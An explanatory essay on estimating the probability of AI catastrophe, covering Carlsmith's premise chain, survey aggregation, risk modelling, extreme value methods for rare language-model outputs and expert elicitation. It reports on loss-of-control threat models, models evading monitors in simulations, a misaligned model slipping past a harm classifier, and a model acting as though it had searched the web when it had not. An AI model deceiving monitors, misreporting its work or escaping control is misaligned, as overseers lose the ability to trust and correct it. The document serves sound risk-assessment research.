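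NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' had been. Even a record with only two failures can be enough to settle a disagreement like this one.

The managers' figure did not come from a full assessment of the shuttle's components, so it is not direct evidence against the method. But the two accidents illustrate the most common ways such an assessment goes wrong. *Challenger*'s booster rockets had two rubber rings at each joint, one a backup for the other. Cold weather stiffened both, and hot gas escaped. Multiplying the rings' separate failure rates would have greatly understated the risk on a cold morning. Fukushima had a similar common-cause failure. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed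 flooded most of its emergency generators.

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and managers came to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem. Analysts who leave a scenario out of an estimate in effect give it a probability of zero, however carefully they estimate the rest.

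The NRC still combines probabilistic risk assessment with engineering judgment in much of its regulation. Its inspectors can check an analyst's estimate of how likely a pump is to fail against the records of thousands of pumps, but few steps towards an AI catastrophe have records like that.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to divide an AI catastrophe into steps is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

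| Premise (by 2070) | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
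| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable and said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

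Carlsmith's estimate dates from 2021, when he still had to ask whether anyone would build planning systems of this kind. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes leading AI systems as beginning to act over longer horizons with less human oversight. The official also wants a different probability, the risk if the company goes ahead. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other credences unchanged gives about 10%.

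An estimate built from six steps is very sensitive to its inputs. If every step has a probability of 50%, the product is 1.6%. At 70% it is 12%, and at 90% it is 53%. Two people could both call each step "likely" and reach estimates that differ by a factor of four or more. Someone who wants a low answer can get one without entering a number that looks extreme, since six steps at 10% each give the company's figure of one in a million.

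### Whether long chains make estimates too low

Critics of such chains, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that they push estimates down. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so an analyst can lower the answer by adding steps. If she splits one nearly certain step into five and gives each 90%, she cuts the total to about 59% of what it was.

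Carlsmith discusses this problem and two related ones. People may not fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, and so underestimate the probability of the later ones. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone with no strong incentive to build a dangerous system built one out of scientific curiosity. His total is therefore a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, and he would add a percentage point or two for routes that do not fit the premises.

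He replied that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes really do require many steps. A bias in one estimation method does not show that another is better. He also restated the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

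For the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed people would build artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The estimates built from steps were therefore about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct ones. This fits the critics' argument, but the survey cannot show which estimates were closer to the truth, and the difference is small compared with the disagreement between respondents.

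### The average and the typical case

Multiplying the average answers hides that disagreement, so Bates ran a simulation that chose one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half of the 5,000 runs gave a probability below 3%, and about one in 20 gave 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean, which describes a typical run. The ordinary average of the runs was about 9.6%. The geometric mean is lower because a very low answer affects a product more than a very high one. Six steps at 60% give 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the result to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back to only 1.3%. Most runs include at least one low answer and have a low result, while the few without one have a very high result. The more the answers to each question differ, especially by factors of ten or more, the further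 the typical result falls below the average.

The ordinary average is the relevant figure for deciding whether to allow a risk. Suppose the official thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The geometric mean is 1%, but if a thousand officials in her position each approved a different project, about 50 would end in catastrophe. Her overall probability is therefore about 5%, the ordinary average. Bates accepts that people can dispute which figure represents fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the conclusion that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, researchers can learn more by finding out which than by refining the average.

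The same arithmetic can make a low estimate much less reassuring. Suppose the company's analysts give one in a million as their middle estimate and are 95% sure that the true figure is within a factor of 100 either way. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 16 in a million, above the official's limit of one in 100,000. She would need to ask for the range as well as the middle estimate.

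Bates's method treats the answers to different questions as independent, but someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the rest. If an optimist gives all six steps 20% and a pessimist gives them all 90%, their overall estimates are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If a simulation instead picks between their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.8%, because most runs combine answers from both people into a set of views that neither holds. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average nearly doubled, from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, so the typical result was still far below the average.

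### Risk models for current AI

More recent work starts with harms that people can already observe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method based on nuclear risk assessment, published in December 2025. For the misuse of AI, they calculate the harm expected in a year as the product of four factors:

Expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

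Small changes compound. If AI increased each factor by half, the expected harm would be about five times higher.

Analysts first use past incidents and statistics to estimate what each factor would be without AI. They then choose benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. Experts link benchmark results to the factors by estimating, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with help from a system that could solve a given task but nothing harder. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and multiplies them through the model. The output is a range of possible losses, which could support a claim such as 90% confidence that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

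Murray and colleagues also intend the method for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of them. The estimated harm fell in the other two, partly because the language models that stood in for experts had given narrower ranges than the original data. Human experts also assessed a ransomware scenario, and their estimates of the increase in harm were higher than the models', in some cases ten or more times higher.

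The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet. It aims to make disagreements visible so that other people can correct parts of the estimate. One small test suggests that this can work. The researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. He objected to all three because he knew how cyberattacks usually go.

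The method has gaps that matter more for a catastrophe than for ordinary crime. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues give routes outside the model a probability of zero, though they acknowledge that such routes exist. They think their approach probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately. Analysts estimating the risk of loss of control also lack a baseline like the one that cybercrime without AI provides.

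### Why the engineering method fits AI poorly

Jackson and colleagues discussed these problems with 22 experts at a workshop and published the results in September 2026. One problem is that a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current models assume that none are. That assumption is rarely justified for AI, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

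Suppose the company gets its estimate of one in a million by multiplying the probabilities for six steps, each with a 10% chance of going wrong. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the superintelligence is secretly working against its developers, in which case each step has a 90% chance of going wrong. The overall chance for each step can still be exactly 10%, so the official could check the steps one at a time and find no error. But the chance that all six go wrong is now about one in 190, more than 5,000 times the company's estimate.

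Workshop participants also thought that many current models give only lower bounds, because they cover a small part of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a company decide which danger to deal with first, but a regulator checking whether a risk is below a limit needs an upper bound. Adding detail may not help, since every new step needs its own data or judgment, and a very detailed model can look more accurate than it is.

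Most models also describe a single moment. A fault tree assumes that its parts stay the same, but attackers and defenders change their tactics, sometimes within hours. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that event trees need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control might not have. Event trees also trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, so they miss dangers that arise when every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. The paper recommends starting from who is supposed to control what, then looking for ways that control could become unsafe. This method can find scenarios that a tree leaves out, but it does not produce a probability.

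Some researchers accept less precision to cover more risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an adaptation of nuclear and aerospace methods. Its users look for dangers by working forwards from what an AI system can do and backwards from possible harms, and they place each risk in a broad band instead of calculating a single figure. But a band that covers several orders of magnitude may include values both above and below the official's limit.

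Jackson and colleagues found no way to validate a model without observed outcomes, but they suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the same precaution reduces the risk most in all of them, that result may be useful even when their estimates of the total risk differ widely. It would help a company choose its precautions, but the official would still not know whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

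### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate such a total anyway. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three of his students at MIT define the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. They named it after Compton's supposed estimate of three in a million, though they call the story apocryphal and give a figure ten times higher. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark calculated a 90% probability for a superintelligence and said that companies "have to calculate the percentage".

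The 90% figure comes from a simplified model in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. It depends on the model's assumptions holding for systems that nobody has built, so the official has no more reason to rely on it than on the company's one-in-a-million figure.

The constant also covers only a single attempt to keep a system under control, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* points out that the chance of staying in control falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With a 1% risk each time and one attempt a month, the chance of losing control within ten years is about 70%. Even if the risk were one in a million each time, the total over those 120 attempts would be about 12 in 100,000, well over the official's limit.

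### What researchers can measure now

Researchers can already measure some of the components in today's systems. Huang and colleagues divide loss of control into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They tested 13 leading models on 29 tasks, scored each model on each factor and multiplied the three scores. They then placed the models in simulations and counted how often each completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. Models with higher combined scores did so more often, with a correlation of 0.84.

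The researchers compared a prediction built from components with an observed outcome, a check that most AI risk models lack. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.5. The same team designed the simulations around the qualities it had scored, so the match may be closer than it would be elsewhere. The result is a score, with no rule for turning it into a probability. It suggests which of two current models is more likely to misbehave in a simulation, but not how likely either is to escape control in the world.

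The table separates what people can observe today from what only a superintelligence could reveal.

| Component | Measurable now | Unknown until the system exists |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How current models perform on cyber, biological and long autonomous tasks | What a superintelligence could do that no existing test covers |
| Motive | How often current models protect themselves or seek power in staged conflicts | Whether its goals would match its developers' intentions |
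| Evading oversight | How often current models deceive a monitor in simulations | Whether any monitor could understand its actions |
| Deployment | What companies have released, and after what warnings | Whether they would hold back a far more profitable system |
| Human response | How quickly people detect and stop today's incidents | Whether people could regain control from a more capable opponent |

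The last steps before a catastrophe are the most uncertain. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI systems which had already caused $1 trillion of damage would permanently disempower humanity. Had he chosen 4%, his total would have fallen from about 5% to 0.5%, and no experiment on current models could show which figure is more accurate. Huang and colleagues can count failures because their simulations are contained, but a contained simulation cannot reproduce a worldwide struggle for control, so analysts have to estimate that step by extrapolating from much smaller harms.

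## Extrapolating from small events to extreme ones

Scientists can sometimes estimate how often an extreme event happens by counting smaller ones. The asteroid estimates described earlier are the best example. By July 2018, a database of US government sensor data held 748 fireballs, the very bright meteors that small asteroids and comets produce when they hit the atmosphere. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that, over about three orders of magnitude in energy, impacts with ten times the energy were roughly a tenth as common.

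### Power laws

Statisticians call such a pattern a power law. If events of at least size x₀ happen r₀ times a year, then events of at least size x happen r(x) times a year, where:

r(x) = r₀ × (x/x₀)^(−α)

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, so extreme events are relatively common when α is low.

*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) approximates the yearly number of impacts by asteroids at least D metres wide as 20 × D^(−2.4). That gives about one impact every 13 years for asteroids at least 10 metres wide, and about one every 800,000 years for those at least a kilometre wide. The exponent is higher than the one for fireballs because it applies to width, and energy rises with the cube of width. An exponent of 2.4 for width corresponds to 0.8 for energy.

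The same formula applies to deaths. Suppose events that kill at least 1,000 people happen once every 10 years. An event that killed all 8 billion people would be 8 million times larger. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be rarer by the square root of 8 million, or about 2,800 times, so it would happen about once every 28,000 years. With an exponent of 1, it would be 8 million times rarer, so it would happen once every 80 million years.

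| Tail exponent | One event killing 8 billion people in | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28,000 years | 1 in 280 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 million years | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 | 80 million years | 1 in 800,000 |

If the official's limit of one in 100,000 applied to a century, the risk would be acceptable only if the exponent were above about 0.87. She would need a lot of data to establish that. The standard error of an exponent estimated from *n* events is about α/√n, so 100 events and an estimate of 0.75 would give a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The interval between extinctions would then be anywhere from 140,000 to 16 million years. At one event per decade, recording the 100 events would take 1,000 years.

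The formula also puts no upper limit on deaths, but no event can kill more people than exist. The power law must therefore stop at extinction, and there is little reason to expect it to hold exactly up to that point.

### How astronomers check the extrapolation

Estimates of how often asteroids hit also depend heavily on the exponent. Objects a few centimetres wide make visible flashes when they hit the Moon. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) extrapolates from one set of these flashes to lunar impacts by objects more than 10 metres wide, using exponents from three earlier studies. An exponent of 2.18 gives one impact in about 8 years, 2.28 gives one in 14 years, and 2.70 gives one in 140 years.

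But astronomers can also find asteroids with telescopes, calculate their orbits and work out how often they should hit the Earth. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) uses a decade of telescope observations to estimate that objects about 10 metres wide hit the Earth about once every 17 years. Satellite records of fireballs suggest about once every 10 years, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. The two methods give similar answers even though they have different sources of error.

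Even among asteroids, the power law relating number to size differs between small and large ones. *NEO Population, Velocity Bias, and Impact Risk from an ATLAS Analysis* (2020) cites a prediction that the exponent changes at a width of about 200 metres, where asteroids' physical structure also changes. In the paper's own tentative fits, a tenfold increase in width made asteroids about 600 times rarer among the smaller ones but only about 30 times rarer among the larger ones. Extending the trend from small asteroids would therefore greatly underestimate the number of large ones.

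Astronomers can discover such a change because they can see large asteroids before one hits. They can also use physics to estimate how much damage an impact of a given energy would do. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the unknowns in AI concern technological progress and governance, and that nobody has a comparable physical model of either.

### What extreme value theory guarantees

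Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result resembles the better-known theorem that averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve. As samples of independent values from the same distribution grow, their rescaled maximums may settle into a stable pattern. If they do, that pattern must belong to one of three families.

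A related result describes how far values go beyond a high threshold *u*. For many distributions, the chance that a value above *u* exceeds it by more than *y* is approximately:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and extreme values are much rarer. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite maximum.

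This lets an analyst extrapolate without knowing the whole distribution. But the analyst must estimate ξ from the data, and the theory does not determine how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good. Curves that fit the same observations can also diverge beyond them. The power law fitted the 748 fireballs better than a log-normal curve, but the log-normal, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, also fitted acceptably.

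The most important assumption in extrapolation is that the same process produces both the small events and the extreme ones. A century of records from a river might support a good estimate of the worst flood that rain could cause. Those records would be useless for estimating the flood from an upstream dam collapse, because none of the recorded floods had that cause. With more records of rain floods, the estimate would be more precise but would still leave out dam collapses.

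### Estimating rare outputs of language models

AI developers face a smaller version of the same problem. They may test a language model on thousands of queries before users send it billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing could still happen often. Since 2024, researchers have tried two main solutions. They either make the rare behaviour more common and then adjust the estimate to compensate, or extrapolate from the queries on which the model came closest to failing.

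Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared both approaches on three very small models. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true rates by running the models on about 4 billion random inputs of each kind. The estimation methods could run a model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling performed best. It favours inputs likely to produce the output, then reduces their weight to compensate, so an input sampled 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur counts for one-thousandth as much.

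Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often five larger models would answer harmful requests. They adjusted each model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers and corrected the estimates for the adjustment. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Harmless-looking changes in wording had enormous effects. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but with the worst of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000.

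Another method reaches a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) take the prompts that produced the most extreme responses in one batch, search near them for prompts that do worse, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, the third reaches behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations, and tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for problems such as extremely long answers. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the estimates varied substantially when the researchers changed it. They warn that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour happens in use.

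The closest equivalent to the asteroid calculation is a method from Anthropic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability *p* that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it did not do so in the test. They convert *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that the share of queries scoring above ψ should approximately follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

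log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten scores, then extends the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

In its main experiment, "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, it mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

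These tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set and drew both sets of queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail on much smaller extrapolations. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

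Schwarzer and Niekum explain one way this happens with an experiment in which users try to make a model reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The straight line then described only the ordinary prompts, while the worst result came from an optimised attack. They also prove that even if test and deployment inputs are very similar by two standard statistical measures, their worst cases can differ by an arbitrarily large amount when the deployment is large enough.

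### From one model to a more capable one

Despite these errors, a developer can use such methods to learn about an existing model. The model stays the same between testing and deployment, the developer can run it again, and recent conversations show roughly what users will ask. None of this is true of a superintelligence that the developer has not built.

Training can also change the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this lowered the highest probability of a leak on new passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude. A forecast based on the original model would have been worthless for the retrained one, despite their identical size and design. This training made the model safer, but other training could make a model more dangerous without any sign of it in the earlier model's scores.

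OpenAI has had some success in predicting how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new one write the next reply. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

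This method forecasts a new model's behaviour by running the new model, so it could not help the official decide whether to let a company build one. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model, although it usually did better where the rates changed substantially. Consecutive models can therefore be similar enough for the old rates to be a reasonable guide. But Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about a model that is suddenly much more capable than its predecessor. They add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

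A more capable system would also be harder to measure. Angell and colleagues use another AI system to classify answers as harmful, and acknowledge that a sufficiently strong misaligned model could evade detection. If harmful answers were labelled harmless, the extrapolated risk would be too low, even if the line fitted the data well.

### Could incident counts support an estimate?

An analyst might collect real AI incidents, rank them by damage and fit a power law. To get a useful exponent, she would need many incidents from the same process. AI systems change so quickly that she would have to either pool the failures of very different systems or use only those of current systems, which would leave her with few serious incidents. The number of incidents also rises as more people use AI, so a growing count does not by itself mean that each system is becoming more dangerous.

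Selective reporting can distort the exponent too. Suppose that each year 1,000 incidents cause at least $10,000 of damage and 10 of those cause at least $1 million. Incidents 100 times as large are 100 times as rare, so the exponent is 1. Suppose also that the public hears about all 10 of the largest incidents but only a tenth of the others. The analyst counts 109 incidents, of which 10 are large, and estimates an exponent of about 0.5. In the earlier example, lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.5 changed the estimate from one extinction in 80 million years to one in 28,000. If companies hid their worst incidents instead, the estimated exponent would be too high and the estimated risk too low.

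Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, but loss of control would still differ in kind from the incidents on record. The damage so far has been limited because people could stop or repair the systems involved. That limit would disappear if a system became able to prevent people from stopping it. The damage from earlier incidents would not show how close a system was to gaining that ability. A system could even cause less damage than usual while gaining the ability to resist correction.

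The change in mechanism could also mean that extrapolating from smaller incidents overstates the danger. For example, a serious but survivable incident might lead governments to impose controls that make larger ones much less likely. Incident records can show which failures are happening and whether safeguards work against them, but they cannot provide a tail exponent for loss of control.

### Adding imagined events to the record

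Carpenter and colleagues warn against assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Their "Dark Speculation" proposal would have one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate group with insurance experience estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

The idea comes from a US government programme on terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The request specified the wind speed and the neighbourhoods the radioactive material would reach. No such attack had happened, but insurers could compare the affected area with the properties and workers they covered.

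For AI, the underwriters would estimate a yearly rate λ for each scenario and an average loss L if it happened. An agency would combine these with estimates for events that had already occurred:

Expected yearly loss = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ + …

The agency would publish the result and repeat the process with another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters separate because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. The underwriters would be free to give a frightening scenario a probability close to zero. Detailed scenarios could also show where someone could intervene, such as when a would-be attacker tries to get access to a laboratory.

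The terrorism exercise is a limited precedent because it asked insurers mainly for the losses from an attack and did not ask how likely the attack was. Insurers know what they have insured, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriters' estimates can't be checked against reality if the imagined event never happens. They assume in their mathematical model that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but underwriters who shared a mistaken view of AI would all err in the same direction.

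Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst who ignores imagined scenarios would underestimate the risk. But they measure this against the estimate that includes those scenarios, so the calculation shows only how far the two estimates differ, not which is closer to the truth. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That is plausible for finding dangers and planning responses, but less convincing for a numerical total, which could become less accurate if the underwriters greatly overestimated the new scenarios.

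The total excludes events that nobody has imagined, and a misaligned superintelligence might deliberately make such events more likely. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that it could learn which scenarios people had prepared for and choose a different one, and they recommend keeping some scenarios secret. But secrecy would make it harder for outside experts to check the estimates or notice what the writers had missed.

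## What experts, forecasters and AI models answer when asked

When engineers have neither useful test results nor a record of failures, they often ask experts, and the official could do the same. An expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine people's probability estimates. Researchers have run several on AI catastrophe, and in November 2026 one of them published 241 AI models' answers to the same kind of question.

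### How an elicitation works

The organisers of a forecasting study first define the event, the deadline and any conditions precisely enough that people could not later disagree about whether the event had happened. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute counts an event as a global catastrophe only if more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. This definition settles most borderline cases, but it excludes a permanent loss of human control in which few people die.

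Training comes next, because experts on a subject may have little practice in stating probabilities. They typically try questions with known answers and check how often the truth falls outside their ranges. Trainers also warn them about common errors such as anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

Each expert then answers alone and writes down their reasons. If a respected colleague spoke first, the others might adjust their numbers to match, and the organisers would not learn how much the group had disagreed. Many organisers ask for a low and a high value before the best estimate, since people who begin with a single number tend to choose too narrow a range around it.

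The experts compare answers only after this. Discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and spread evidence, and the experts do not have to agree afterwards. In a Delphi study, the organisers circulate an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, then ask everyone again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study with three rounds and 272 experts. Finally, the organisers combine the answers, usually by taking a median or some kind of average.

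An elicitation can ensure that a number represents what an expert believes, but it cannot supply evidence the expert lacks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

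### Weighting experts by their test results

Some experts judge uncertainty better than others, so an organiser might want to give the better ones' estimates more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the best-known way to do this, which he called the classical model.

Each expert answers perhaps 20 test questions whose answers the organisers know but the expert does not. For each question she gives a low, a middle and a high value. She chooses them so that, in her view, the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. The three values create four intervals. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 out of 20. Cooke measures the mismatch as:

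D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in an interval and sᵢ is the share that did. D is zero if they match exactly. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. (For *N* questions, 2N × D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

Suppose the true answers fall 1, 8, 10 and 1 across one expert's four intervals. Her calibration score is about 0.97. Another expert gives ranges that are too narrow, and the true answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 across his intervals. Half of them lie outside the ranges he was 90% sure of, and his score is about 0.00014.

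Cooke also scores how informative the experts are, because someone could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. He multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score to get their weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff. If the two experts were equally informative, she would have about 7,000 times his weight. The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

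Beard and colleagues noted that nobody can calibrate experts on unprecedented events by testing them on questions with known answers. Organisers can test a volcanologist with data from eruptions she has not studied, but they have no such data on how a superintelligence behaves. Questions about next year's benchmark scores would test only how well experts understand current AI systems.

Experts might not differ much in accuracy on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that specialists in AI and other fields were about as accurate overall as generalist forecasters. Weighting the two groups' forecasts by those results would barely have reduced their disagreement about extinction.

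### The 2022 tournament

That tournament is still among the most elaborate attempts to find out what informed people think about human extinction. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in several global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

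The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Estimates within each group varied even more. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12% and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 1%, while another quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' chart. Only about 30 AI experts answered, so replacing a few of them could have moved their median noticeably.

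Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not materially shift either side's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if the participants were looking for support for what they already believed, since nobody could prove a forecast for 2100 wrong any time soon.

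The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

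The sceptics and the concerned group worked together to find questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between them by only one point. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, for example through a major fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and how extreme it would be.

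### Larger surveys and the 2026 panel

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

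The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI could by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In the second scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe to AI.

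The 10% figure is the closest of these results to what the official wants to know, because it assumes that people succeed in building very capable AI. Estimates without that assumption also include the chance that nobody succeeds, which makes them lower.

| Group | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
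| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
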